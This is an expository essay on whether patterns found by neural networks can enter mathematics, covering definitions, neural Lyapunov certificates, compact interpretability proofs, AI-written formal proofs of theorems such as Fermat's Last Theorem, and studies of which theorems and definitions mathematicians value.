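Knowing that the graph determines the polynomial also doesn't give mathematicians a convenient way to calculate it. *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (Caselli and Marietti, 2026) gives a method that uses only the shape of the graph. It works for a family that includes every interval whose lowest permutation has at most one pair out of order. Caselli and Marietti were already working on the conjecture when OpenAI published its manuscript, and they consider their approach worthwhile whether or not that proof turns out to be correct.

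The Kazhdan–Lusztig case supports the reply, since a new term turned an unnamed pattern into an exact theorem. But mathematicians built that term, unlike D, from a few ideas they already had, after noticing something odd about what influenced the network. The theory of definition guarantees that D exists for every trained model, but not that the model's pattern also has a short definition that mathematicians can use in proofs.

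### New primitive terms and new axioms

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) list criteria for a system that discovers mathematics by itself. Two are that it should work in an open-ended language able to express new concepts, and that it should propose new definitions. Explicit definitions can satisfy both criteria without any risk to existing theorems. A more radical step is to add a primitive term, which has no definition and gets its meaning from new axioms.

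Adding a symbol that existing terms cannot define can be harmless. Suppose we add a symbol c to arithmetic, with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on forever. No ordinary number satisfies all of them, so c is not shorthand for any number that arithmetic can already describe. But any single proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, so we can replace c with a large enough ordinary number and the proof still works. The addition is therefore conservative, meaning that it lets us prove nothing new in the old vocabulary, even though c is not eliminable.

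Adding a word for "true" has a larger effect. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so the word has to be a new primitive. If we give it the natural axioms and allow it in proofs by induction, we can prove that the standard axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel had shown that those axioms cannot prove this if they are consistent. The new result is a statement in the old vocabulary, so conservativeness fails. Many logicians welcome the result anyway, but their confidence in it rests on the axioms about truth, which they find convincing.

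A trained network's weights already define what it calculates, so naming that calculation requires no new primitive. People are more likely to be tempted to add an axiom when a pattern fits millions of examples but nobody can prove it. Lean allows this and can list the axioms a proof depends on, but its kernel does not check whether they are true. Suppose someone assumed the 0.99 rule for polyhedra because it fit a large collection of small solids. For a prism with a 100-sided base, the rule gives 101 faces and Euler's formula gives 102. Lean would then accept a proof that 101 = 102, and from that a proof of any statement.

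## The reply that a theorem can be about an object nobody has described

Naming a pattern by a network's own formula puts the whole network into the statement of the theorem. Another reply is that the statement can leave the network out. To state that an object with a certain property exists, mathematicians only need to define the property. The object itself only has to appear in the proof, where a program can check it, so on this view people need to understand only the statement.

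### Witnesses

Pierre de Fermat believed that 2³² + 1, or 4,294,967,297, was prime. Leonhard Euler disproved this in 1732 by finding the divisor 641, which goes into the number exactly 6,700,417 times. The number 641 is a *witness*, a specific object given to prove that something with a stated property exists. It does not appear in the theorem that 2³² + 1 is not prime. Anyone can check the multiplication without knowing how Euler found 641 or whether it is interesting in any other way.

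A witness could be a three-digit number or something much stranger, such as a formula with 180,000 constants. Lean requires the object and a proof that it has the property, so the witness must be expressible and the proof must be feasible to check.

Some witnesses settle infinitely many cases at once. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the general method. A *proof rule* is a theorem of the form "if a function with these properties exists, then the system behaves as required", and such a function is called a *certificate*. For example, to prove that a program always halts, one can look for a natural number that gets smaller at every step, because a natural number cannot keep decreasing forever. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor replaces a pair (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b. Starting from (48,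 18), it gives (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0). The second number decreases at every step, so the method halts for every pair.

### A trained network as a certificate

Control engineers use certificates to prove that a system settles down. An *equilibrium* is a state in which nothing changes, such as a pendulum hanging straight down. It is asymptotically stable if every path that starts close enough to it stays close and eventually converges to it. With the equilibrium at 0, a *Lyapunov function* on a region around it is a function V such that:

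- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other state x in the region
- V decreases along every path, except at the equilibrium itself.

Abate compares V to stored energy, which runs down until the system comes to rest. If such a function exists, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use a small system with two variables, x and y, which change at the rates

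x′ = −x + xy and y′ = −y.

No polynomial V works for the whole plane. For example, the natural first guess is the squared distance from the origin, x² + y². Its rate of change is 2x·x′ + 2y·y′ = 2x²(y − 1) − 2y². At x = 3 and y = 2 this is 18 − 8 = 10, so the guess fails because V is increasing there.

The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² does work. If we write s for x²/(1 + x²), which is always at least 0 and less than 1, the rate of change is

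2s(y − 1) − 2y² = −2[(y − s/2)² + s(1 − s/4)].

Neither term in the square brackets can be negative, and both are zero only when x = y = 0. So V decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium, which proves the system is stable.

No general method exists for finding such a function, so researchers have started training networks to be one. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues with popularising the approach, which pairs a network with a program that searches for counterexamples. The search is necessary because, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) points out, training uses finitely many samples but stability has to hold throughout a continuous region. Any state the search finds that breaks a condition is added to the training data, and training resumes. The loop ends when the program proves that no counterexample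 exists.

The networks in *Hyperlyve* consist of flat pieces joined at their edges, which makes the conditions easier to check. On each piece, V takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that V is positive. The slope of V is also constant on each piece, so only the system's own equations vary within it. In one example with the system above, a candidate network with eight hidden units divided a square around the origin into 16 pieces. It violated the conditions in ten of them, and each violation supplied a counterexample for further training. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking these networks is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

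The region next to the equilibrium needs particular care, because V and its rate of change both approach zero there. Some earlier methods could certify stability only outside a small neighbourhood around it. The method in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) covers every state in the verified region.

A quantity that always falls is a regularity in how the system moves, so here proof validates a machine-found pattern that nobody has named. The inexactness of training, an obstacle in the previous section, matters much less because a Lyapunov function only has to satisfy some inequalities, and many functions do. If V falls fast enough, a small error in the weights won't make it rise.

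### Compact proofs

The Lyapunov network helps to prove something about another system. If the object of interest is the pattern inside a network, the theorem has to be about that network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved theorems of this kind in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each theorem guarantees that a particular network is right on at least a certain share of its inputs.

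The task was to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The team trained 151 small transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models. On average, the transformers were right 99.92% of the time.

Each proof includes a program that calculates a percentage from the network's weights, and an ordinary mathematical argument that, for any weights, this percentage is never higher than the network's true accuracy. A record of the program running on a particular network completes the proof, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in that record.

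The *brute-force proof* runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, and it requires no understanding of how the network works.

The shorter proofs use an explanation that the team found by inspecting the network's weights. The network first assigns some "attention" to each of the four numbers, then copies the numbers in proportion to it. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the input 10, 40, 25, 30, the 40 therefore gets more than 200,000 times as much attention as the 30, and the network outputs 40. The other parts of the network, such as those that record the order of the numbers, have almost no effect.

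The *cubic proof* uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, so the program only has to check simple sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For the input above, these include (10, 40, 10, 30) and (25, 40, 25, 30). If the network is right on every such sequence formed from an input, it must be right on the input too. The number of cases grows with the cube of 64 instead of the fourth power, and the program also saves work by reusing intermediate results.

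The *sub-cubic proofs* use more of the explanation. Small numbers get little attention, so the program can group all numbers well below the largest and check only the worst case.

| Proof by Gross and colleagues | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a rougher treatment of attention | about 2²¹ | 31.6% |

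The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the program has to assume the worst case, so an incomplete explanation gives a low guarantee even for an excellent network. The guarantee of 70.2% therefore doesn't mean that the network is wrong on the other 29.8% of inputs. The gap between the guarantee and the true accuracy measures how much the explanation leaves out.

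The gap between a network's proven and actual accuracy is not enough to judge an explanation, because the length of the proof also matters. Checking every input by brute force leaves no gap but explains nothing. Proof length is not enough either, since there is a very short but useless proof that any network is at least 0% accurate. A good explanation makes it possible to guarantee high accuracy with a short proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical study of research on the inner workings of networks, connects the strength of the guarantee and the length of the proof to two traditional virtues of explanations, accuracy and simplicity. Neither measure depends on whether anyone finds the explanation familiar.

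Gross and colleagues also tested whether better explanations give higher guarantees. Some of their sub-cubic proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of a number, which is truer of some networks than of others. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted this description more closely. The relationship was loose, since even the clearest trend accounted for only about 41% of the variation.

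### Rival explanations of the same networks

Grading explanations by proof is most useful when people disagree about how a network works. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to networks that combine rearrangements of five items. The network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. In algebra, the 120 rearrangements form a *group*, and combining them is the group operation.

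Two teams had already explained such networks in different ways. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each neuron sorts the rearrangements into blocks called cosets. One coset, for example, contains every rearrangement that sends item 2 to position 4. Matrix representations and cosets are both standard topics in algebra.

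Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation, based on sets of points that the matrices only shuffle among themselves. They coined the term *ρ-set* for such a set. The corners of a tetrahedron are a ρ-set for rearrangements of four items, because every rearrangement of the corners corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the solid. For five items, one ρ-set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. In this explanation, the network has neurons for every pair of points in the set, and their outputs add up to favour the correct answer.

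To grade an explanation, a program builds an idealised network that follows it exactly. For each input, the program then calculates how far the correct answer is ahead of the others in the idealised network, and how much the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right. A false explanation can never raise the guarantee above the true accuracy. It only produces an idealised network too far from the real one to guarantee much.

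The team trained 100 networks. The coset explanation gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% for all of them. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and its proofs took about a third as long as brute force. For roughly half, it gave a guarantee of 0%. The team looked into these failures and found a gap in its own understanding, because many of the networks worked differently from the explanation. Some, for instance, had no neurons for some of the pairs.

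Experiments on the networks had been less able to distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one. Stander's team had supported the coset explanation by altering parts of a network and measuring the effect. Wu and colleagues ran the same experiments on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply, and the results still seemed to support it.

So a term the team had just invented earned a better grade than one from the textbooks. This shows that the test doesn't favor familiar terms, but there are two reasons not to make too much of it. First, a grade of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because someone has to turn the explanation into a program and may do it badly. The networks did have the coset structure, and a better program might have made more use of it. Second, the ρ-set is not very unfamiliar. An individual neuron fits the ρ-set description exactly when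 it fits both of the earlier ones, and much of what was new concerned how the neurons work together.

### Larger networks

These networks are tiny, and the method works less well on larger ones. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each of several matrices in their network with a simple approximation. Each approximation introduced only a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the original work, concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks in the long run, because a proof has to rule out every accidental interaction between their parts.

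Some more recent research has kept strict proof and tried to automate it or narrow the claim. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive a proof from a *crosscoder*, a second network that redescribes the first one's internal activity as a combination of simpler features. In principle, nobody would then have to write a new proof by hand for each model. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model. The error term in the proof measures how much the features interfere with each other, so it also shows where the explanation is incomplete.

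In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) study *circuits*, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task. They prove that, for every image in a small neighbourhood of given examples, the output of the circuits their method finds stays within a fixed distance of the full network's output. When they chose circuits by testing samples instead, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits met this standard, depending on the dataset. Their method produced circuits of similar size that always met it, but it was much slower, taking about ten minutes per circuit for handwritten digits instead of a third of a second.

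Simplicity can be hard to measure. Suppose a network's output equals its input bit b, and one circuit calculates b + a + a, where adding two equal bits gives 0. Removing any single term can change the answer, so the circuit looks as small as possible. But removing both copies of a leaves the answer unchanged, so a method that removes one part at a time can miss the simplest explanation.

ARC's approach replaces proofs with estimates. In *surprise accounting*, an explanation's grade is the number of bits of surprise in it plus the number that remain once one has it. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 input combinations contributes one bit, as if a coin had come up heads 256 times. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which usually outputs TRUE, reduces the total to about 107 bits. Also noticing that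 the bottom half of the circuit calculates the opposite of the top half reduces it to 23 bits. All 23 are in the explanation, and no surprise remains, because "something or its opposite" is always true. The two parts of the total correspond to a proof's length and tightness, but both are measured in bits.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* takes this reply furthest. It allows an explanation to be as large as the network it explains and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm uses the explanation to estimate the network's average output. The explanation is good if the estimate is at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs for the same computing time.

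So far this works for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of networks with random weights without running them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their best methods sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. However, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the methods depend on the weights being random and would need to change for trained networks.

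Even very small trained networks can be hard to understand. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters, the researchers could work out from the weights that it would make about one error in 13,000. They more or less understood one with 32 parameters. In one with 432 parameters, they worked out what five of the 16 hidden neurons do, but could not turn this into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

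### Whether a bound on behaviour identifies the pattern

People chose all the properties in these theorems, such as "stable" and "outputs the largest number", and a theorem about such a property is useful only to someone who understands it. A critic could add that a bound on a network's behaviour does not identify the pattern the network uses. With enough computing time, one could prove by brute force that the knot network predicts the signature correctly for 78% of the knots on some long list. Knot theorists would learn nothing from the proof that they hadn't already learned by testing the network.

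Defenders can accept that people choose the question. Fermat knew what a divisor was, but Euler's proof that 641 divides 2^32 + 1 doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The property being proved can also involve very few concepts. The theorem about circuits requires only a network, a part of it and a maximum distance between their outputs, without any concept of what is in an image. Similarly, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare models' internal representations to estimate whether the same interpretation fits both.

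Defenders can point to the proof instead of the theorem to show what the pattern is. The theorem that a group network is at least 95% accurate doesn't mention ρ-sets, but its short proof depends on labels that assign each neuron to one. Brute force could prove the same theorem without labels, so the shorter proof is evidence that the labels describe something real about how the network works, even if nobody had thought of ρ-sets before.

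This reply works well for networks whose correct outputs researchers can calculate from the inputs, such as a network that finds the largest of four numbers. It works less well for the discoveries mathematicians care about most. The knot network's weights contain no information about why a knot's geometry should be related to its signature. Researchers might prove that the network calculates roughly half the natural slope throughout a range of inputs, which would identify its pattern. They would still need a theorem connecting the signature to the slope to conclude anything about signatures.

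For Lyapunov functions, that connecting theorem dates from 1892, when Aleksandr Lyapunov proved that any function with the right properties guarantees stability, so a network only needs those properties. Knot theorists had no comparable theorem to start from.

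## The case that choosing definitions brings familiarity back

Even when a theorem is about an object nobody has described, people choose which property the object must have and which definitions to add to the language. Some critics of machine-made mathematics think these choices bring familiarity back.

A definition is neither true nor false. Mathematicians could count 1 as a prime without losing any truths, but it would be less convenient. Every natural number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order. If 1 were prime, 6 would be 2 × 3 and also 1 × 2 × 3, so mathematicians would have to restate this theorem for "primes other than 1".

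The formal rules also allow infinitely many definitions. We could name the numbers with eleven divisors that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, or those with twelve such divisors, or thirteen. A machine could list theorems about such terms forever. Gangloff (2026) notes in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that a 1957 baseline for automated reasoning listed true statements one by one, which yields almost nothing that anyone would call mathematics.

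So somebody has to decide which terms to keep, and that choice can't be settled by proof. According to this argument, people favour terms connected to what they already know. If so, familiarity still determines which true statements get written down, even though it no longer determines which statements are true. A machine's pattern could be real and provable but never become a theorem, because nobody thought its definition worth having.

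The knot study is a small example. Mathematicians named the natural slope and proved a theorem about it, but nobody has done either for the machine-found formula that predicted signatures slightly better. They may have preferred the slope because it looked familiar, but it is also much shorter, has a geometric meaning, and was found three years earlier.

### Three meanings of "familiar"

People might call a concept familiar because it resembles one they understand, because they can learn it, or because it helps with questions they already ask. These reasons often, but not always, apply together.

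| Concept | Resembles a known concept | People can learn it | Helps with an existing question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural slope of a knot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers with eleven divisors that leave remainder 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| √−1 in the sixteenth century | No | Yes | Yes |
| A term defined by a knot network's 180,000 weights | No | No | Perhaps |

The square root of −1 is the most instructive of these examples. Sixteenth-century algebraists had a formula for solving cubic equations. For x³ = 15x + 4, it gives the cube root of 2 + √−121 plus the cube root of 2 − √−121, although no number they knew had a negative square. Rafael Bombelli worked out that the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1. They add up to 4, which is a solution because 64 = 60 + 4. The new number was strange, but it helped answer a question people were already asking, and students now learn it at school.

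The argument depends on the claim that people prefer concepts that resemble the ones they have, because otherwise unfamiliarity would be no reason to leave a pattern out. If mathematicians rejected a concept only when nobody could learn it or when it was useless, human abilities and interests would still shape mathematics, but a pattern unlike anything known would have a fair chance, as √−1 did.

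Those who defend something like this argument mostly have learning and use in mind.

### Proofs that people can follow

After an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, De Toffoli and Duede asked what mathematicians want from a proof (*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*). For most of history, they write, nobody could prove a new theorem without understanding the ideas that make it true. Experts could then share and discuss those ideas. An intelligible proof also lets a reader check the result, at least in principle, without trusting anyone else.

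Ordinary proofs have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. The standard explanation of why they work anyway is that someone could always turn them into formal proofs, so the formal proof is the ideal and the ordinary proof approximates it. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that large numbers of machine-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to adopt a different ideal.

Readers must learn a proof's terms to follow it. An ideal of intelligibility would therefore count against a definition made of 180,000 weights, but not against a definition just for being new, since textbooks introduce new terms in every chapter. De Toffoli and Duede say that the ideas in proofs have generally emerged from existing knowledge, but this leaves open whether they could come from somewhere else.

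Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) deal with definitions more directly in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They argue that a proof can pass every formal check and still contribute nothing to mathematics. To contribute, the proof must help people understand the subject, and the statement it proves must be interesting, meaning that mathematicians learn something from it that matters to their goals. A statement can be uninteresting because it is trivial or because it concerns structures with too few links to the rest of mathematics.

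Weatherall and Wolfson anticipate the reply that perhaps every theorem is interesting to somebody. It follows an old joke that there are no uninteresting numbers, because the smallest uninteresting number would be interesting for that very reason. They answer that by "interesting" they mean contributing to what mathematicians are actually trying to do, and generating sentences that a proof system allows is not one of their goals.

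They argue that much of the most important work happens before any proof: "Definitions are where mathematicians identify what they find interesting." They quote the geometer Yuri Manin, who wrote that mathematicians are more troubled by not knowing what an author means than by not quite knowing whether it is correct.

They then imagine a machine that writes its own definitions and conjectures, proves theorems about them, and predicts which ones mathematicians will like. They worry that the machine would learn the taste of a fixed group of people, while mathematicians' interests keep changing. They also worry that, even if people kept updating the machine, its theorems would exist for the wrong reasons. In their view, a contribution to mathematics grows out of someone's understanding of earlier ideas, and machine-written text is "essentially sterile" until a mathematician engages with it.

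The point about changing interests weakens the case for familiarity. Weatherall and Wolfson's own history includes Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895, which was full of errors but launched algebraic topology. One of Poincaré's false claims led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied mathematicians for a century. Few of the field's questions could have interested anyone before its concepts existed. If new concepts can change what people find interesting, unfamiliarity may only delay their acceptance.

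The worry about reasons concerns what counts as taking part in mathematics more than which definitions are worth keeping. A theorem found by accident is just as true and just as useful to other people. Weatherall and Wolfson also accept that a machine might develop new theorems and then write textbooks and lectures to teach them, much as a person would, and that this could help mathematicians.

Their remaining requirement is that new concepts be well integrated with existing mathematics. A new concept can meet this requirement without resembling familiar ones, because a theorem can link them. For example, the cubic formula linked √−1 to ordinary equations without making it look like an ordinary number.

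### The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Specialists in formal proof have a more practical complaint, which concerns what people can do with a proof once a machine has written it.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The company's model, Claude, wrote the proof in 11 days, largely autonomously. It contains 13 million lines of Lean, roughly six times as many as Mathlib, and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long.

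Kevin Buzzard, who was already leading a project to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and confirmed that it checks out. In Xena's *FLT* (2026) he reports that it takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, on a machine with 96 processor cores. The code follows an exposition of Wiles's argument from 1995. It handles only prime exponents of 17 and above, but others had already formalised a proof for the smaller odd primes.

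Buzzard congratulated Anthropic and added that the work contains "essentially nothing" new mathematically. He had been 99.9% sure that the proof was right, and as far as he could tell the code faithfully follows the early literature. He was excited by the prospect of machines checking current research and exposing incomplete arguments.

He is also continuing his own project, which has £1 million in funding over five years. He has promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, where others can build on them, and to create a document people can use to explore a more modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will write such a document.

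Six weeks later, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the 13 million lines probably have "little ongoing value". Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, so the code's only value could be in what people did with it afterwards. They want formal mathematics that helps people generalise results, connect different fields and find unexpected applications. They also want to keep improving the concepts. They say part of the joy of formalising by hand is discovering that you can make a concept more elegant, more efficient or better suited to its purpose.

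In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. produced a machine-written formal proof of results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. A team of mathematicians was already formalising the 8-dimensional case. The team tried to clean up the company's code, decided it wasn't worth the effort, and went back to writing its own version, with a lot of help from AI.

The Fermat case is poor evidence that mathematicians judge work by its resemblance to familiar mathematics. Experts had studied the argument in Anthropic's code for thirty years, so it was about as familiar as advanced number theory gets. They still expected to get little from the code, so familiarity was not enough to make it valuable.

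Another case suggests that familiarity is not always necessary either. In September 2026, OpenAI announced solutions that blow up in finite time for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Avigad and colleagues call the written proof mostly incomprehensible but say the accompanying Lean proof left little doubt that the result is correct. The formal proof therefore settled an open question. They still consider it a mixed blessing, partly because of worries that focusing only on correctness discourages exploration and understanding.

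The difference was in how useful people found the results. They learned something they wanted to know from the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result. They already knew what the Fermat code proved, and they did not expect to build on the code. That expectation could be wrong, since someone may yet find a use for its 29,500 machine-checked intermediate theorems.

### Grading proofs and grading definitions

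Referees can grade a proof because the statement fixes what the proof has to establish. Nobody has a comparable way to grade a definition.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Thirty experts refereed the answers. For seven problems, at least one system gave an answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The team considers finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions at least as important as proving things. But it tests only proofs, because it has no concrete proposals for experiments to measure whether AI systems can produce useful definitions.

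This fits the claim that proof does not choose between definitions. It does not show that familiarity makes the choice instead.

The trial also suggests that machines, like people, tend to favor known concepts. One problem was analogous to one its author had already solved in print. Three systems solved it by adapting the published proof, and several answers reused the author's terms, such as "bends", without citing the paper. On a different problem, one system found a correct approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. Machines can therefore depart from familiar approaches, but letting a machine trained on human mathematics choose the definitions would not by itself remove its tendency to use existing vocabulary.

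### Which results mathematicians single out

Whether mathematicians prefer what resembles existing mathematics is partly an empirical question. Gangloff studied it using choices people had already made about theorems in Mathlib. The study included about 237,000 theorems written by hand. Contributors had marked 3,205 theorems as the main results of their files. Curators had put some on lists, such as one of 100 famous theorems and one of undergraduate topics. And 1,684 had acquired names, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

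For each theorem, Gangloff calculated 15 features that are available as soon as someone has proved it. They include the size of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, and the height of the theorem, which is the length of the longest chain of earlier results it depends on. Two others relate directly to resemblance. *Novelty* measures how different a theorem is from the most similar earlier entry in the library, and *surprisal* measures how improbable the text of the statement is according to a language model.

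A simple statistical model then learned how much weight to give each feature. Its score is how often it ranks a theorem that people singled out higher than one from the same subfield that they didn't. Guessing would score 50%. For comparison, Gangloff asked a large language model to rate how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem, without showing it the theorem's name.

| Predictor in Gangloff's study | Main results | Curated lists | Named results |
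|---|---|---|---|
| Height alone | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| All 15 features | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model, shown the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Features and language model together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

Information about how often later proofs used a theorem added almost nothing to the features.

Mathematicians also agreed to a surprising extent. Gangloff fitted one set of weights to all three kinds of choice and compared it with weights fitted to each kind separately. For main results, the common weights scored 75.8% and the separate ones 78.3%, or 25.8 and 28.3 points above chance, so the common weights kept 91% of the predictive power. They kept 99% for curated lists and 98% for named results. Giving each subfield, such as algebra or probability, its own weights made the predictions slightly worse. In a separate collection of research papers, individual authors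 showed stable tastes of their own, but these were small compared with what they shared.

Defenders of the familiarity argument can cite this agreement, which suggests that a common human standard decides which theorems get attention. Gangloff points out, however, that people with the same education may agree only because they have learned to value the same things. The common weights also worked fairly well in Metamath, another formal library, where they scored 76.9% at predicting which theorems come from the list of 100, against 77.8% for weights fitted to Metamath itself. But Mathlib's curators use the same list, so this is not a very independent test.

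The standard itself looks less like a preference for the familiar. The common weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, rest on long chains of earlier results and draw on several subfields. A program can calculate these features without knowing which theorems are famous. With the other features held fixed, a theorem scored higher if it was more novel and lower if it was closer to the results used in its proof.

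In contrast, statements scored lower when a general-purpose language model assigned them low probability (high surprisal). When one of two theorems was listed or named, it was the one with lower surprisal about 70% of the time, although surprisal alone did no better than chance at finding main results. This could reflect a real preference for familiar-looking statements. Famous theorems could also have low surprisal because they appeared many times in the language model's training text, in which case they became familiar after they were chosen.

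Gangloff found that knowledge of the *canon*, the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks, mattered mainly for the curated lists. On a subset of about 24,000 theorems, where the language model was also given the proofs, it roughly tied with the features on main results and named theorems but led by 4.5 points on the lists. If it had only memorized famous statements, it should also have led on named theorems and lost its lead on the undergraduate topics, but it did neither. Gangloff concludes that the model had information about the mathematical community that no description of a theorem contains. Being part of established mathematics therefore does help a theorem get onto a list, but such lists mostly record what people accepted long ago.

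Choosing a definition is perhaps more like choosing among several close versions of a theorem. Gangloff had a language model write variants of about 1,500 theorems, such as special cases and generalisations, and kept those that an automated prover could prove. Without clues from the surrounding file, the features ranked the version in Mathlib above all its variants only 33% of the time and the language model did so 34% of the time, compared with 21% for random guessing. Most of what makes people choose one version remains unexplained.

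The study is mainly about theorems, but it also tests definitions directly. Contributors had marked 2,735 of Mathlib's 43,306 hand-written definitions as the main ones. In predicting which definitions were marked, the features that had worked well for theorems scored 60.9%, even after Gangloff refitted the weights, and the language model scored 54.9%. The best predictor was how much later entries used the definition, at 67.7%. Once a definition's current use was known, its form did not help predict its later use.

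If people kept definitions mainly because they resembled known ones, a language model trained on existing mathematics should probably have done better than 54.9%. The result fits the idea that people value definitions for their use. But all 43,306 definitions were already in Mathlib, and no study of the library can count any strange concepts that mathematicians discarded before writing them down. Use may also depend on familiarity, since people can only use definitions they know about. And a pattern that a machine has just found has no record of use to help someone decide whether to define it.

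## The case that definitions are judged by what they make provable

A pattern that a machine has just found has no record of use, but mathematicians can define a term for it, try to prove things with that term, and keep it if the results are worth having. *Fruitfulness* is the degree to which a definition leads to further theorems, shorter proofs or links between fields. If mathematicians choose definitions for their fruitfulness, they can accept a concept unlike anything they know, because nobody has to recognise it in advance.

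### The Legendre symbol

Tappenden, in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, defends this kind of view with an example from number theory. Take an odd prime p. A number is a square modulo p if it leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by p. For p = 7, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 leave remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1. So 1, 2 and 4 are squares modulo 7, and 3, 5 and 6 are not. The *Legendre symbol* (n/p), in which the slash does not mean division, records the answer:

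- (n/p) = 1 if n is a square modulo p and p does not divide n
- (n/p) = −1 if n is not a square modulo p
- (n/p) = 0 if p divides n.

For example, (2/7) = 1, (3/7) = −1 and (14/7) = 0.

Number theorists use the symbol to state the law of quadratic reciprocity. For two different odd primes p and q, the law connects two questions that seem to have nothing to do with each other: whether p is a square modulo q, and whether q is a square modulo p. The answers agree unless both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and then they disagree. With the Legendre symbol, one line covers both cases:

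(p/q) × (q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4).

For 3 and 7, (3/7) is −1, and (7/3) is 1 because 7 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. The product is −1. The exponent on the right is (2 × 6)/4 = 3, so the right side is also −1.

The symbol shortened proofs too. Carl Friedrich Gauss's first proof of the law went through eight cases, and Dirichlet used a slightly more general symbol to reduce them to two.

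But the symbol may only hide the cases inside a definition. Tappenden points out that one could "unify" the study of milkshakes and Saturn by inventing a word for anything that is a milkshake or Saturn. A definition in three cases looks like the same trick, useful only because people like short formulas.

Tappenden answers that mathematicians can investigate whether the symbol is artificial, because it is a function with its own properties. For instance, (mn/p) always equals (m/p) × (n/p), which isn't obvious from the three-case definition. Since 3 and 5 are both non-squares modulo 7, this rule implies that 15 is a square modulo 7, and it is, because 15 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7.

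Stronger evidence came later, from the search for similar laws about cubes and higher powers, which required mathematicians to extend the whole numbers. Nearly two centuries after Leonhard Euler first studied the subject, this work led to Artin's reciprocity law, which includes the laws for squares, cubes and higher powers as special cases. The law's central function, the Artin symbol, reduces to the Legendre symbol in the original problem about squares.

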